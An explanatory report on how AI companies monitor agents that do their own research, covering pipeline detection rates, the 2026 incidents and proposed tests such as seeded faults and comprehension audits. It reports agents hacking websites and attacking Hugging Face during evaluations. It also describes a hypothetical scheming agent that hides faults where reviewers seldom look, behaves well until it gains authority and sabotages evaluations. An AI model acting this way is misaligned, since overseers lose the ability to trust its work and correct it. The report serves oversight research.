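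Anthropic has also used AI to review its own safety case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for its August 2026 risk report, and published the model's review in the report. The review criticised the company. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it raised a concern he shares, that a developer who knows how it will measure alignment is likely to end up optimising for the measurement. This criticism is useful, and readers can assess it without trusting the model, but it doesn't show them what else the model saw in the company's records and failed to mention.

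### What the companies have not tested

AI companies have tested parts of their monitoring, but a fault has to pass through several steps before a person acts on it. The monitor has to cover the work and flag the transcript. Later filters have to keep the flag, the summary has to preserve the problem, and a person has to recognise it. If the monitor flags 90% of faulty transcripts, the later steps keep half of those, and people recognise 45% of the faults that reach them, the whole process catches

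0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 20%

Improving the monitor from 90% to 99% would raise this only to 22%, while doubling the share that people recognise would raise it to 40%. These rates are invented, except for the 45%, which comes from the experiment on small programming tasks. But Anthropic's later steps do remove nearly all of the flags. People outside the company don't know how many serious faults are among the discarded ones, and Anthropic may not know either.

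Companies test monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic publishes the share of these transcripts that its monitors flag, but not the share that pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends publishing that second share, along with the share that human reviewers then escalate.

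OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI notes that this is weak evidence of the monitor's sensitivity if employees catch only obvious cases. For example, if there were 100 faulty transcripts and employees noticed only the ten most blatant, a monitor that caught only those ten would match the employees' record, but its sensitivity would be 10%.

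Anthropic has acknowledged some of the gaps. In April 2026 it corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to make clear that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Pistillo and colleagues quote its August risk report, in which Anthropic admits that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". These are the last two steps before anyone decides what to do about a flagged transcript. Pistillo and colleagues also report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

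Outsiders have tested some of the automated steps. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, inserted failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts to see which ones automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people at the next stage of review. Their organisation runs such tests, so they have an interest in more of them, but GovAI identifies much the same gap.

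The published tests described here use synthetic attacks that imitate deliberate harm, so they don't measure how well the monitoring pipelines catch honest mistakes. The automated reviewer that checks Anthropic's code for bugs comes closer to doing this, but finding a bug in a code change is different from judging whether a conclusion follows from an experiment.

Coverage has been another weakness. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, which implies that some of this use had gone unmonitored until then. The company had already missed three serious incidents in which agents hacked real websites during evaluations that unintentionally gave them internet access. As thezvi points out, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.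 Because Anthropic had kept the records, it could reconstruct what had happened, but by then the agents had finished their work.

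## How missed faults could lead to a lasting loss of oversight

Anthropic could reconstruct its missed incidents because its records were intact and its staff knew what to look for. Recovery is harder when a fault damages the tools people would use to find it. If an agent makes an evaluation too lenient, later models score better than they should, and nobody has a reason to look for a mistake when the scores are good.

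Faults like this could build up from one generation of models to the next. The argument that they might has five premises:

1. Agents do work that shapes later models.
2. Some faults in that work pass review.
3. Some of those faults weaken the training data, evaluations or monitors that people rely on to find later faults.
4. Later agents receive wider scopes because earlier audits were clean.
5. Correcting a fault comes to take longer than building new work on top of it.

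If all five hold, people could lose the ability to tell whether new models meet their intentions, and each new model could make that ability harder to regain.

The agent that made the evaluation suite too easy shows how this might begin. Suppose the company chooses training data for its next model by keeping whatever raises the score on that suite. The company then favours data that teaches models to answer short, easy questions. The next model does well on the suite, so the company gives the agent three months instead of three weeks to build another one. By the time customers complain about how the model handles long documents, the company has to redo two suites and a model.

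Nobody in this scenario intended harm, but Pistillo and colleagues describe a more sinister version, which they call a "misalignment cycle". An agent with goals that its developers didn't intend influences its successor's training to give the successor similar goals, and sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed them. The successor is more capable, so it can do the same more effectively.

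### What deception would add

Joe Carlsmith separates these two kinds of danger in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), an essay about using AI systems to research how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some problems arise even if the systems aren't working against anyone, mainly because people find it hard to evaluate the research. Others arise only if the systems are scheming, meaning they pretend to cooperate while pursuing their own goals.

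None of the five premises strictly requires deception, but deception would make most of them more likely to hold.

| Premise | With honest error alone | What deception would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents shape later models | Holds for any agent that does this work | Nothing |
| 2. Faults pass review | Reviewers overlook mistakes | The agent puts faults where reviewers seldom look |
| 3. Faults weaken later checks | Some mistakes happen to fall in the checks | The agent aims at the checks |
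| 4. Clean audits widen scopes | People take missed faults for an absence of faults | The agent behaves well until it has more authority |
| 5. Correction falls behind | Work piles up faster than people can check it | The agent hides or undoes corrections |

Chance alone can easily produce the third row. If 40 of the agent's 4,000 changes are faulty and 200 changes affect the scoring code, about two faults will fall in the scoring code on average. Suppose there are exactly two, and a reviewer reads all 200 scoring changes but has only a 45% chance of noticing each fault, the rate in the experiment with silent defects. The chance that the reviewer misses at least one is 1 − 0.45² ≈ 80%. An agent that wanted to weaken the suite could put all 40 faults in the scoring code.

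The cause of a fault also affects how far people can rely on an agent's past record. Honest mistakes don't depend on whether anyone is watching, so an audit of past work is a reasonable guide to similar work in future. A scheming agent could behave well while it expected audits, then misbehave once the stakes were higher.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge. This conclusion is about what agents could do, and the misalignment cycle would require much more, because agents would also have to influence how their successors turn out.

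### Routine work that shapes later models

The first premise is the best supported. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. One participant, who worked at a leading AI company, was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards during training. He could not have made nearly that many himself. AI companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

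One objection is that people still make the most important contributions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, researchers there said their work advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

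Anthropic had already replied to this kind of objection in *When AI builds itself*, arguing that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That reply is about the speed of progress. The argument about oversight needs only a simpler reply, that faults in minor contributions can matter too. A routine script that filters training data wrongly can affect a whole model, and it probably gets less attention than a new idea would.

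People also still set the direction of research and approve major decisions. This is a safeguard, since they can refuse to train on a thousand environments that nobody has checked. But they rely on evidence that agents helped to prepare, and in the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people usually chose the option their agent had been assigned to favour. Pistillo and colleagues expect review to become harder if agents begin to set research priorities, because people could then lose track of both which goals the agents are pursuing and how.

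### Faults that nobody has a reason to look for

Anthropic's own code provides some evidence that faults get through review. The company checked its automated Claude reviewer against the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Engineers had missed all of them, so about two thirds would have got past both the engineers and Claude. These rates wouldn't apply to bugs in general, because the check excluded bugs that were caught before they could cause an incident.

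The agents' failures in the shadow evaluations of July 2026 don't count against the second premise, though sceptics can cite them as evidence that agents aren't good enough at research to do this kind of damage. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, but they had spent months on the same questions, as AI as Normal Technology explains, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Few pieces of delegated work get such a demanding reader, and weak research does more harm when a company accepts it unread than when an expert rejects it.

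A better objection is that faulty research often fails visibly when people use it. A training method that doesn't work produces a worse model, and a broken data pipeline crashes. Companies discover many faults this way without auditing anything, and there is no reason to think this will stop.

Even if agents make evaluation mistakes without bias, the mistakes that remain uncorrected can mostly make new models look better than they are, because staff are more likely to investigate disappointing scores than good ones. Suppose agents make 100 honest mistakes, half of which make models look worse than they are and half of which make them look better. If staff fix 80% of the first kind but only 20% of the second, 10 mistakes that make models look worse will remain, along with 40 that make them look better.

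Real-world use limits this effect for many abilities, but much less for safety. A model that scores 80 on long documents but handles them like a model that deserves 60 will disappoint customers, and outsiders also run their own tests. But if an evaluation exaggerates how well a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching, customers are unlikely to notice.

### What a clean record is worth

It makes sense to give more responsibility to an agent that has done well, just as companies do with people. Anthropic makes this comparison, describing how its employees receive more open-ended and important tasks as they gain experience. But an agent can have a good record because its faults were missed.

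Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent's fault rate is 5% or 0.5%, and 60 random audits find nothing. The strength of this evidence is the ratio between the chance of a clean result at the lower rate and the chance at the higher one:

(1 − 0.005·s)^60 ÷ (1 − 0.05·s)^60

The same record of 60 clean audits gives a ratio of 16 if the reviewer is perfect (s = 1), which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. At a sensitivity of 45%, the ratio is 3.4. If faults in the company's tools had reduced sensitivity to 10%, the ratio would be only 1.3, and the audits would provide almost no evidence about the agent.

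Measures of success can have the same weakness. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Less careful reading by staff could account for part of this rise, as it could for the fall in their rate of corrections, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

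Companies also tighten oversight when something goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, extended its monitoring after agents had hacked real websites. This is evidence that staff respond to faults they notice, but the fourth premise is about faults they miss. That premise is still partly a guess, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it widened an agent's scope because an audit found nothing. Claude's share of the work grew quickly in 2026, but better models and pressure from competitors could explain that growth even if audits played no part.

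### Why review becomes the slow step

Companies have more incentive to shorten human review as agents get faster. A project might take 100 hours of research and 25 hours of review. Halving the review cuts the total from 125 hours to 112.5, a saving of 10%. If agents reduce the research to one hour, halving the review cuts the total from 26 hours to 13.5, a saving of 48%.

This is an application of Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. AI as Normal Technology uses the law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of the work that agents do well might make AI progress only slightly faster, if enough other bottlenecks remain. This is reassuring for oversight only while companies are willing to wait for their reviewers. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as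 Claude writes it. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they would rather keep closer oversight.

Even a quick correction can come too late if the company trains new models often. If staff take four months to discover that an evaluation is faulty and the company starts training a new model every six months, they have a chance to fix the evaluation before the next model depends on it. With a new model every three months, at least one will already have been through the faulty evaluation.

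### Whether the damage would grow

Even if all five premises hold, the damage might stay small. Let *m* be the share of faults that a company's checks miss. Suppose each new generation of models adds to this share in proportion to what the checks already miss, at a rate *d*, because some missed faults weaken the checks. Meanwhile, people find and repair weaknesses at a rate *r*. The share that the next generation's checks miss is then

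m × (1 + d − r)

The damage grows only if *d* is larger than *r*. If 10% of faults are missed at first, with *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, the share missed rises to about 25% after five generations. If people make enough independent checks to raise *r* to 0.4, the share falls from 10% to about 6% over the same five generations.

Nobody has published estimates of *d* or *r* for an AI company, and both would be hard to measure. Real damage might also come in sudden jumps, for example when one agent replaces an entire evaluation suite. The model is mainly useful for identifying where people would have to disagree. Someone can accept every premise and still think that ordinary repairs will keep up. Anyone who doubts that repairs will keep up needs a reason to expect them to weaken.

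Experts disagree about how far AI could speed up its own development. Georgetown workshop participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. AI as Normal Technology predicts quick progress where results are easy to verify, such as in making models more efficient, but argues that this is unlikely to lead to explosive progress overall.

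The threat to oversight doesn't depend on who is right. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it could arise even if AI systems don't design their own successors and capabilities don't grow explosively. Faster progress would leave less time for repairs, but a company could also lose oversight slowly if its staff stopped making independent checks.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Repairs depend partly on outsiders, who may notice weaknesses that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey of how staff used the model was too small to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research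 before automating it completely.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The company gave it data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports.

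METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

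A doubling on tasks with clear answers suggests that Anthropic's staff have less time to discover a fault before a more capable model arrives. It doesn't show that research judgement is improving at the same speed, that the company's agents produce twice as many faults, or that its reviewers have fallen behind.

METR saw far more than it could publish. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious gap, because readers can't judge METR's claim that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. METR itself wasn't confident in that claim, since its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

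McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable when the subject is the danger of moving too fast, but it seems less relevant to another change that Pistillo and colleagues report. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was no longer in the study's scope by the time the study ended. The total computing power devoted to safety would reveal much less about how to train a better model than the redacted findings would.

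METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders with only the public version could not have discovered this.

People can also disagree about what the evidence means for a company's own rules. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In November, the company said it might soon reach this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

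### How quickly people responded in 2026

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence on the fifth premise because they show how long people took to notice what agents had done and to stop them.

The fastest response was to the OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September. A person was reading the monitor's flag within 18 minutes of the agent's action, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that staff are supposed to dismiss such a flag or pause the activity within 30 minutes, so this run continued for about five times as long as it should have. The reviewer may have needed that time to understand what was happening or to find someone with the authority to stop the run.

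Two other cases took much longer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. At Anthropic, agents hacked real websites during evaluations that went back to April, but the company disclosed the incidents only on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported.

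| Incident | How people found out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | An automated monitor flagged the run | 18 minutes |
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI investigated after Hugging Face's disclosure | 7 days from the end of the attack |
| Anthropic, from April | Staff reviewed old records | Up to about 4 months before disclosure |

These three cases show that a company can respond within minutes when its monitor covers the work and recognises the behaviour, and that its agents can otherwise do serious harm for days or months before anyone at the company knows. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the delays aren't exactly comparable, since Anthropic must have learned of its incidents some time before disclosing them.

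How serious these cases were depends on the scale people use. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research grade loss of control by severity and persistence. The mildest degree is a deviation, followed by bounded loss of control, in which an event could cause great damage or suffering but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. In strict loss of control, people can't contain the event. The possible triggers include malfunction as well as misaligned goals, so an event can count as loss of control even if no agent deceives anyone.

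Pistillo and colleagues, four of whom also created that scale, describe the incidents of 2026 as the first real series of bounded loss of control. This seems too strong for the September run on its own. An agent broke a rule, but OpenAI stopped it within three hours, and the published timeline lists no major damage. By the definition above, it looks more like a deviation. The attack on Hugging Face fits the label better, because agents harmed another organisation before OpenAI knew they were responsible.

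None of these incidents was a lasting loss of oversight. In each case, people eventually understood enough of what had happened to respond, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents had damaged the records or evaluations people needed to do so. The incidents therefore support the concern that faults will be corrected slowly more than the concern that they will weaken later checks.

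They are even less informative about drift. Contacting a chatbot or attacking a website is a definite action that a monitor can recognise or a victim can report. The agent that slowly made the evaluation suite easier did nothing comparable. Each change looked acceptable when it was made, so a response time would have no obvious starting point. The delay would depend on when somebody next compared the suite with the original, and without a planned comparison it could last through several generations of models.

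## Proposed tests and limits for delegated research

A planned comparison with the original suite would have exposed the agent that made the questions easier, and several research groups have proposed similar routines for delegated work. Some test the human reviewers, while others restrict what an agent can do before anyone has reviewed its work. AI companies have tried few of these proposals on their own research, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from reasoning about how they would work.

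### Seeded faults

A company that doesn't know how many faults its reviewers miss can't tell how much to trust an audit that finds none. It could find out by planting known flaws in the work, without telling reviewers where, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do this across all agent activity, including activity that automated monitors don't cover.

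Pistillo and colleagues would count the flaws that neither monitors nor people identify, but that wording leaves a loophole. In the earlier example of a monitoring pipeline, the monitor flagged 90% of faulty transcripts but people recognised only 20%. The company could report that it misses 10% of flaws if a monitor's flag counts as identification, but it would have to report 80% if a person must recognise the flaw. They evidently intend the stricter count, since they want the measure to include failures by human reviewers, but regulators would have to spell this out.

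US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images as airport screeners examine them, and measures how often the screeners spot the weapons. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, and only the organisers know the correct results. A laboratory may still know which samples are tests, in which case the results show how well it works when it is being careful. Screeners don't learn that a weapon is fictitious until afterwards, so an AI company should copy the airport test if it wants to measure how its reviewers normally work.

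Testing improves detection only if somebody uses the results. In a 2016 report that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the US Government Accountability Office called on the Transportation Security Administration to make its testing data complete and use them fully to improve training.

The number of seeded faults determines how precisely a company can estimate reviewer sensitivity, s. If reviewers see n seeded faults, the 95% margin of error is about

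1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

The table assumes that reviewers catch 45% of the faults, as in the experiment with silent defects. The last column gives the highest fault rate still plausible after 80 clean audits.

| Seeded faults | Caught | Plausible range for s | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 23 to 67% | 6 to 16% |
| 100 | 45 | 35 to 55% | 7 to 11% |
| 400 | 180 | 40 to 50% | 8 to 9% |

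About 100 seeded faults would be enough for most purposes, but they all have to reach a reviewer. Anthropic's filters pass only about 50 of 100,000 flags a week on to people. A company with a similar system would have to place some faults directly among the cases people read, to measure the reviewers, and others at the start, to measure the whole process. At 50 cases a week, reviewers would spend two full weeks reading nothing but the 100 seeded cases. If the company limited seeded cases to one in ten, the test would last 20 weeks, and the company might have replaced its agents by then.

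Seeded faults have to resemble real ones, or they can give a misleading estimate of how many real faults reviewers miss. In the experiment with silent defects, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them, depending on the task. If reviewers find nine real faults and notice 45% of faults, the work probably contained about 20. The estimate would be 12 if they notice 75% and more than 110 if they notice 8%. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a code change with a hidden backdoor, but a company that cares about honest error should also include mistakes such as test data that leaked into training.

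*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related test: copying a company's research environment, instructing an AI system to subvert the work there, and measuring how much of the subversion the company's oversight catches. Using a copy avoids the risk of leaving a seeded fault in real work, but the paper acknowledges that the artificial setting makes the results less realistic. The test also covers only deliberate subversion.

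Pistillo and colleagues accept that tests with seeded faults probably overstate how often reviewers catch real ones, because reviewers may look harder when they expect a test. AI monitors can behave differently when they recognise a test. Seeding also makes faults more common, and people in Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiment missed far fewer targets when targets were common.

A company could deal with much of the extra alertness that testing causes by running the test permanently. If seeded faults always make up a tenth of the cases, that alertness becomes part of ordinary review and helps reviewers catch real faults too. An announced test that lasts one week gives only an upper limit on the share of faults reviewers normally catch. That limit is still useful, because if reviewers catch 45% of faults when they know they are being checked, nobody should assume they catch 90% the rest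 of the time.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a project explain the work without help from AI. The audits are meant to reveal when someone is good at spotting bugs but has little idea what the project does or why.

The auditors first follow a company's code changes, experiments and release plans and choose a contribution, which may include hundreds of agent runs. They can choose it at random, or because it is important, new or shows signs that nobody reviewed it closely. They study the code, design and results before telling the team. The meeting then has to follow soon enough that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.

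The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. They need to understand the design, code and research process thoroughly and know the findings well. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

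| Result | When auditors give it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands every part examined well enough | Nothing, though auditors may recommend improvements |
| Conditional pass | The team fails on a part that isn't critical, or has lost knowledge because someone left | Close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | The team has a critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in something important | Pause every release that depends on the work until an executive has seen to the problem |
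| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | Accept the same restrictions as after a failure until it does |

A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If failures recur or affect critical systems, the company must also withdraw releases that depended on the work.

For the evaluation suite, an auditor might ask the researcher how she knows that the shorter questions still test the reading of long documents. If she could only say that the scores agreed, she might fail the audit, and the company would discover the problem before it used the suite to choose training data. But if she had examined the replacements carefully and wrongly concluded that they were equivalent, she could explain her reasoning and pass, because under the grading rules "errors of scientific judgment are not comprehension failures". These audits can therefore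 show that someone understood the work but not that the work is right, although the auditors would mention the error in their recommendations if they noticed it.

Nobody has piloted the method. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature, and the two worked examples in their paper are fictional cases that they edited from an AI model's output. They also note that the existing licensing examinations for nuclear plant operators test knowledge of engineered systems whose principles are well understood, unlike those of current AI models.

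One proposal is a trial of 22 audits over three months, in which auditors could not stop a release. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the time to train auditors and give them access. To show that the grades are consistent, two auditors grading separately would have to agree at least 90% of the time.

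Consistent grades could still be wrong. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be bad at finding gaps, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the trial couldn't show which. Including a few people who had only read a project's documentation would help, since a good auditor should fail them.

A more serious problem is that auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason not to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that governments could make audits mandatory and prevent companies from choosing their auditors. This would help, but they acknowledge that few organisations have the necessary expertise and that those that do have only a few potential clients.

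### Tracing faults back to their review

Companies can also learn from the real faults that eventually come to light. In the oversight retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose, a company keeps a record of randomly selected outputs from its agents, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each output, it records:

- whether a person reviewed it, and how;
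- how much AI helped with the review;
- what defects people later found, and how serious they were;
- when they found them.

The company can then compare the defect rates of work that received different kinds of review. Some evidence suggests that such comparisons are informative. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects by Shane McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in code review helped predict how many defects appeared after release.

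Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can mislead if the count includes faults caught during review. Suppose two batches of work each contain 100 faults. People review the first batch and catch 45, and nobody reviews the second. Later use exposes a fifth of the remaining faults, which is 11 in the first batch and 20 in the second. The company has now found 56 faults in the reviewed batch and 20 in the other, so review appears to have made the work worse. Counting only the faults found after review gives 11 against 20, which correctly shows that review helped. Another 44 faults in the first batch and 80 in the second remain undiscovered.

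Retrospectives also undercount faults in recent work, because faults take time to come to light. Suppose they do so at a constant rate, after six months on average. By July, about 63 of the 100 faults in a January batch of work will have been found, but only about 31 of the 200 in a June batch. The recorded number has halved even though the true number has doubled. The company could compare the batches at the same age, but it would have to wait until December, when it might already have trained another model.

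A company could estimate the number of undiscovered faults by asking new reviewers to reread a random sample of old work. But they might miss the same faults as the first reviewers, so the estimate would probably be too low.

Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to require more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. People and agents often write an output together, and experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes. Retrospectives are therefore better suited to improving review over several years than to warning a company that its oversight is failing now.

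### Decisions reserved for people

Tests of review don't stop an agent from making decisions that a person should make. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions that only people can authorise. The list could include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model, weakening the monitoring of agents, and choosing which saved version of a model to develop further. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks already covers some important decisions, such as what to include in the main model, but not whether to relax monitoring.

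Even when a company lists the decisions reserved for people, those people may simply accept what their agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to give approvers some deliberately flawed proposals and report how many the approvers reject. They also want companies to disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself.

The test with flawed proposals would be hard to run at a useful size. A company may make only a few dozen reserved decisions a year, so it can't add 100 fake ones without overwhelming the people who approve them. If it added five and the approvers rejected four, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. A test this small could reveal that approvers accept almost everything, but it couldn't show that they are reliable.

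Chan and colleagues suggest an easier way to gather information, a short survey each time somebody approves a major decision. The approver would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made the recommendation. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputation, but a company would still notice if agents began to write most of its recommendations.

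Some researchers doubt that anyone can draw useful lines in advance. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers by Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, in which one respondent said that making a red line more concrete also makes it "more decoupled" from the risk. In the evaluation suite example, a list of major decisions would include none of the agent's 4,000 changes. But a vague list would let a company decide afterwards that a decision hadn't counted. A short, definite list still makes sense for steps that are hard to reverse, as long as the company has another way to catch gradual change.

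### Checkpoints and spending limits

A person can catch gradual drift by stopping the work at planned points and comparing it with the original request. A post on the forum LessWrong, *human guided agentic research a research agenda*, lists questions a person might ask at such a checkpoint: what key decisions did the agent make, which paths did it leave unexplored, and how faithful was the work to the goal? Someone should answer them by examining the work itself, because an agent that has lost track of the goal is likely to report that it is still following it.

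Frequent checkpoints take up people's time, while rare ones let an agent do more work that somebody will have to redo. Let c be the hours a checkpoint takes, λ the average number of times per day that the work goes off course, and w the hours needed to redo each day of bad work. If checkpoints are T days apart and always reveal the problem, the average cost per day is about

c ÷ T + λ·w·T ÷ 2

because the work goes wrong halfway between two checkpoints on average. This cost is lowest when

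T = √(2c ÷ (λ·w))

Suppose a checkpoint takes one hour, the work goes off course once every 20 days, and each day of bad work takes ten hours to redo. The best interval is then √(2 ÷ (0.05 × 10)) = 2 days, with checkpoints and rework together taking an average of one hour a day. Weekly checkpoints would nearly double that total, because redoing the extra bad work would take longer than the time saved on checkpoints. The formula shows that a company should check more often when it expects a fault to do more damage, which applies to most work on evaluations and monitors.

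Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for delegated research. The formula also assumes that someone recognises the problem at the first checkpoint, which requires a clear original request. The researcher's brief for the evaluation suite would probably be too vague for that.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, the RAND research paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Pistillo and colleagues also consider what the agent can use. They contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with one that designs new models and can decide how a successor is trained and evaluated. A mistake by the second agent could do far more damage, even if both work unsupervised for the same length of time.

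Pistillo and colleagues suggest starting with a cap on the computing power that agents can use for experiments without asking. This would limit how far an agent could pursue a direction that nobody had approved. The cap has to apply to groups of agents as well as individuals, since even a limit of $100 each would let Anthropic's 30,000 agents spend $3 million.

However, spending is a poor guide to how much harm a fault can do. A script that filters training data costs almost nothing to run, and the agent that made the evaluation suite easier was saving money. Pistillo and colleagues partly address this by also asking which training runs and evaluation suites agents can use without approval. A company would do better to restrict who can change these than to set a budget for them.

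### The cost of waiting for review

A company could also prevent review from falling behind by making agents stop when the amount of unreviewed work reaches a limit. Agents would then work only as fast as people can check the results, so the company would lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

Anthropic states that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing every wait would let such a session finish five times as fast, but this overstates the delay caused by review, because a session may also be waiting while its user sleeps, attends a meeting or decides what to try next. The user can also switch to another session during a wait, and someone with five such sessions has, on average, one working at any moment.

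The share of time spent waiting also rises as agents improve, even if people review just as quickly. An agent that works for one hour and then waits four hours for review spends 80% of its time waiting. If it becomes twice as fast, it works for half an hour and still waits four hours, so the share rises to 89%. Managers who saw this increase might wrongly conclude that reviewers were getting slower.

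Anthropic seems to be moving towards having its agents wait less for people. Bodkin and colleagues cite a July 2026 document in which Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes several steps in the adoption of AI. Cherny placed Anthropic on step 3, where people manage automated development by exception, and said it was "pushing toward 4", where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

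A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, so some researchers want rules that apply to all companies. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Eli Lifland and colleagues to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and to require a delay before they use a new model for AI research. If staff typically need four months to discover a faulty evaluation, a four-month delay would give them a chance to find it before the company used the new model to develop its successor.

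Others worry that such rules would go too far. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post that an OpenAI employee published in a personal capacity in November 2026, warns of policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI" and ignore economic growth and national security. It also supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, so the disagreement is mainly about how much has to slow down.

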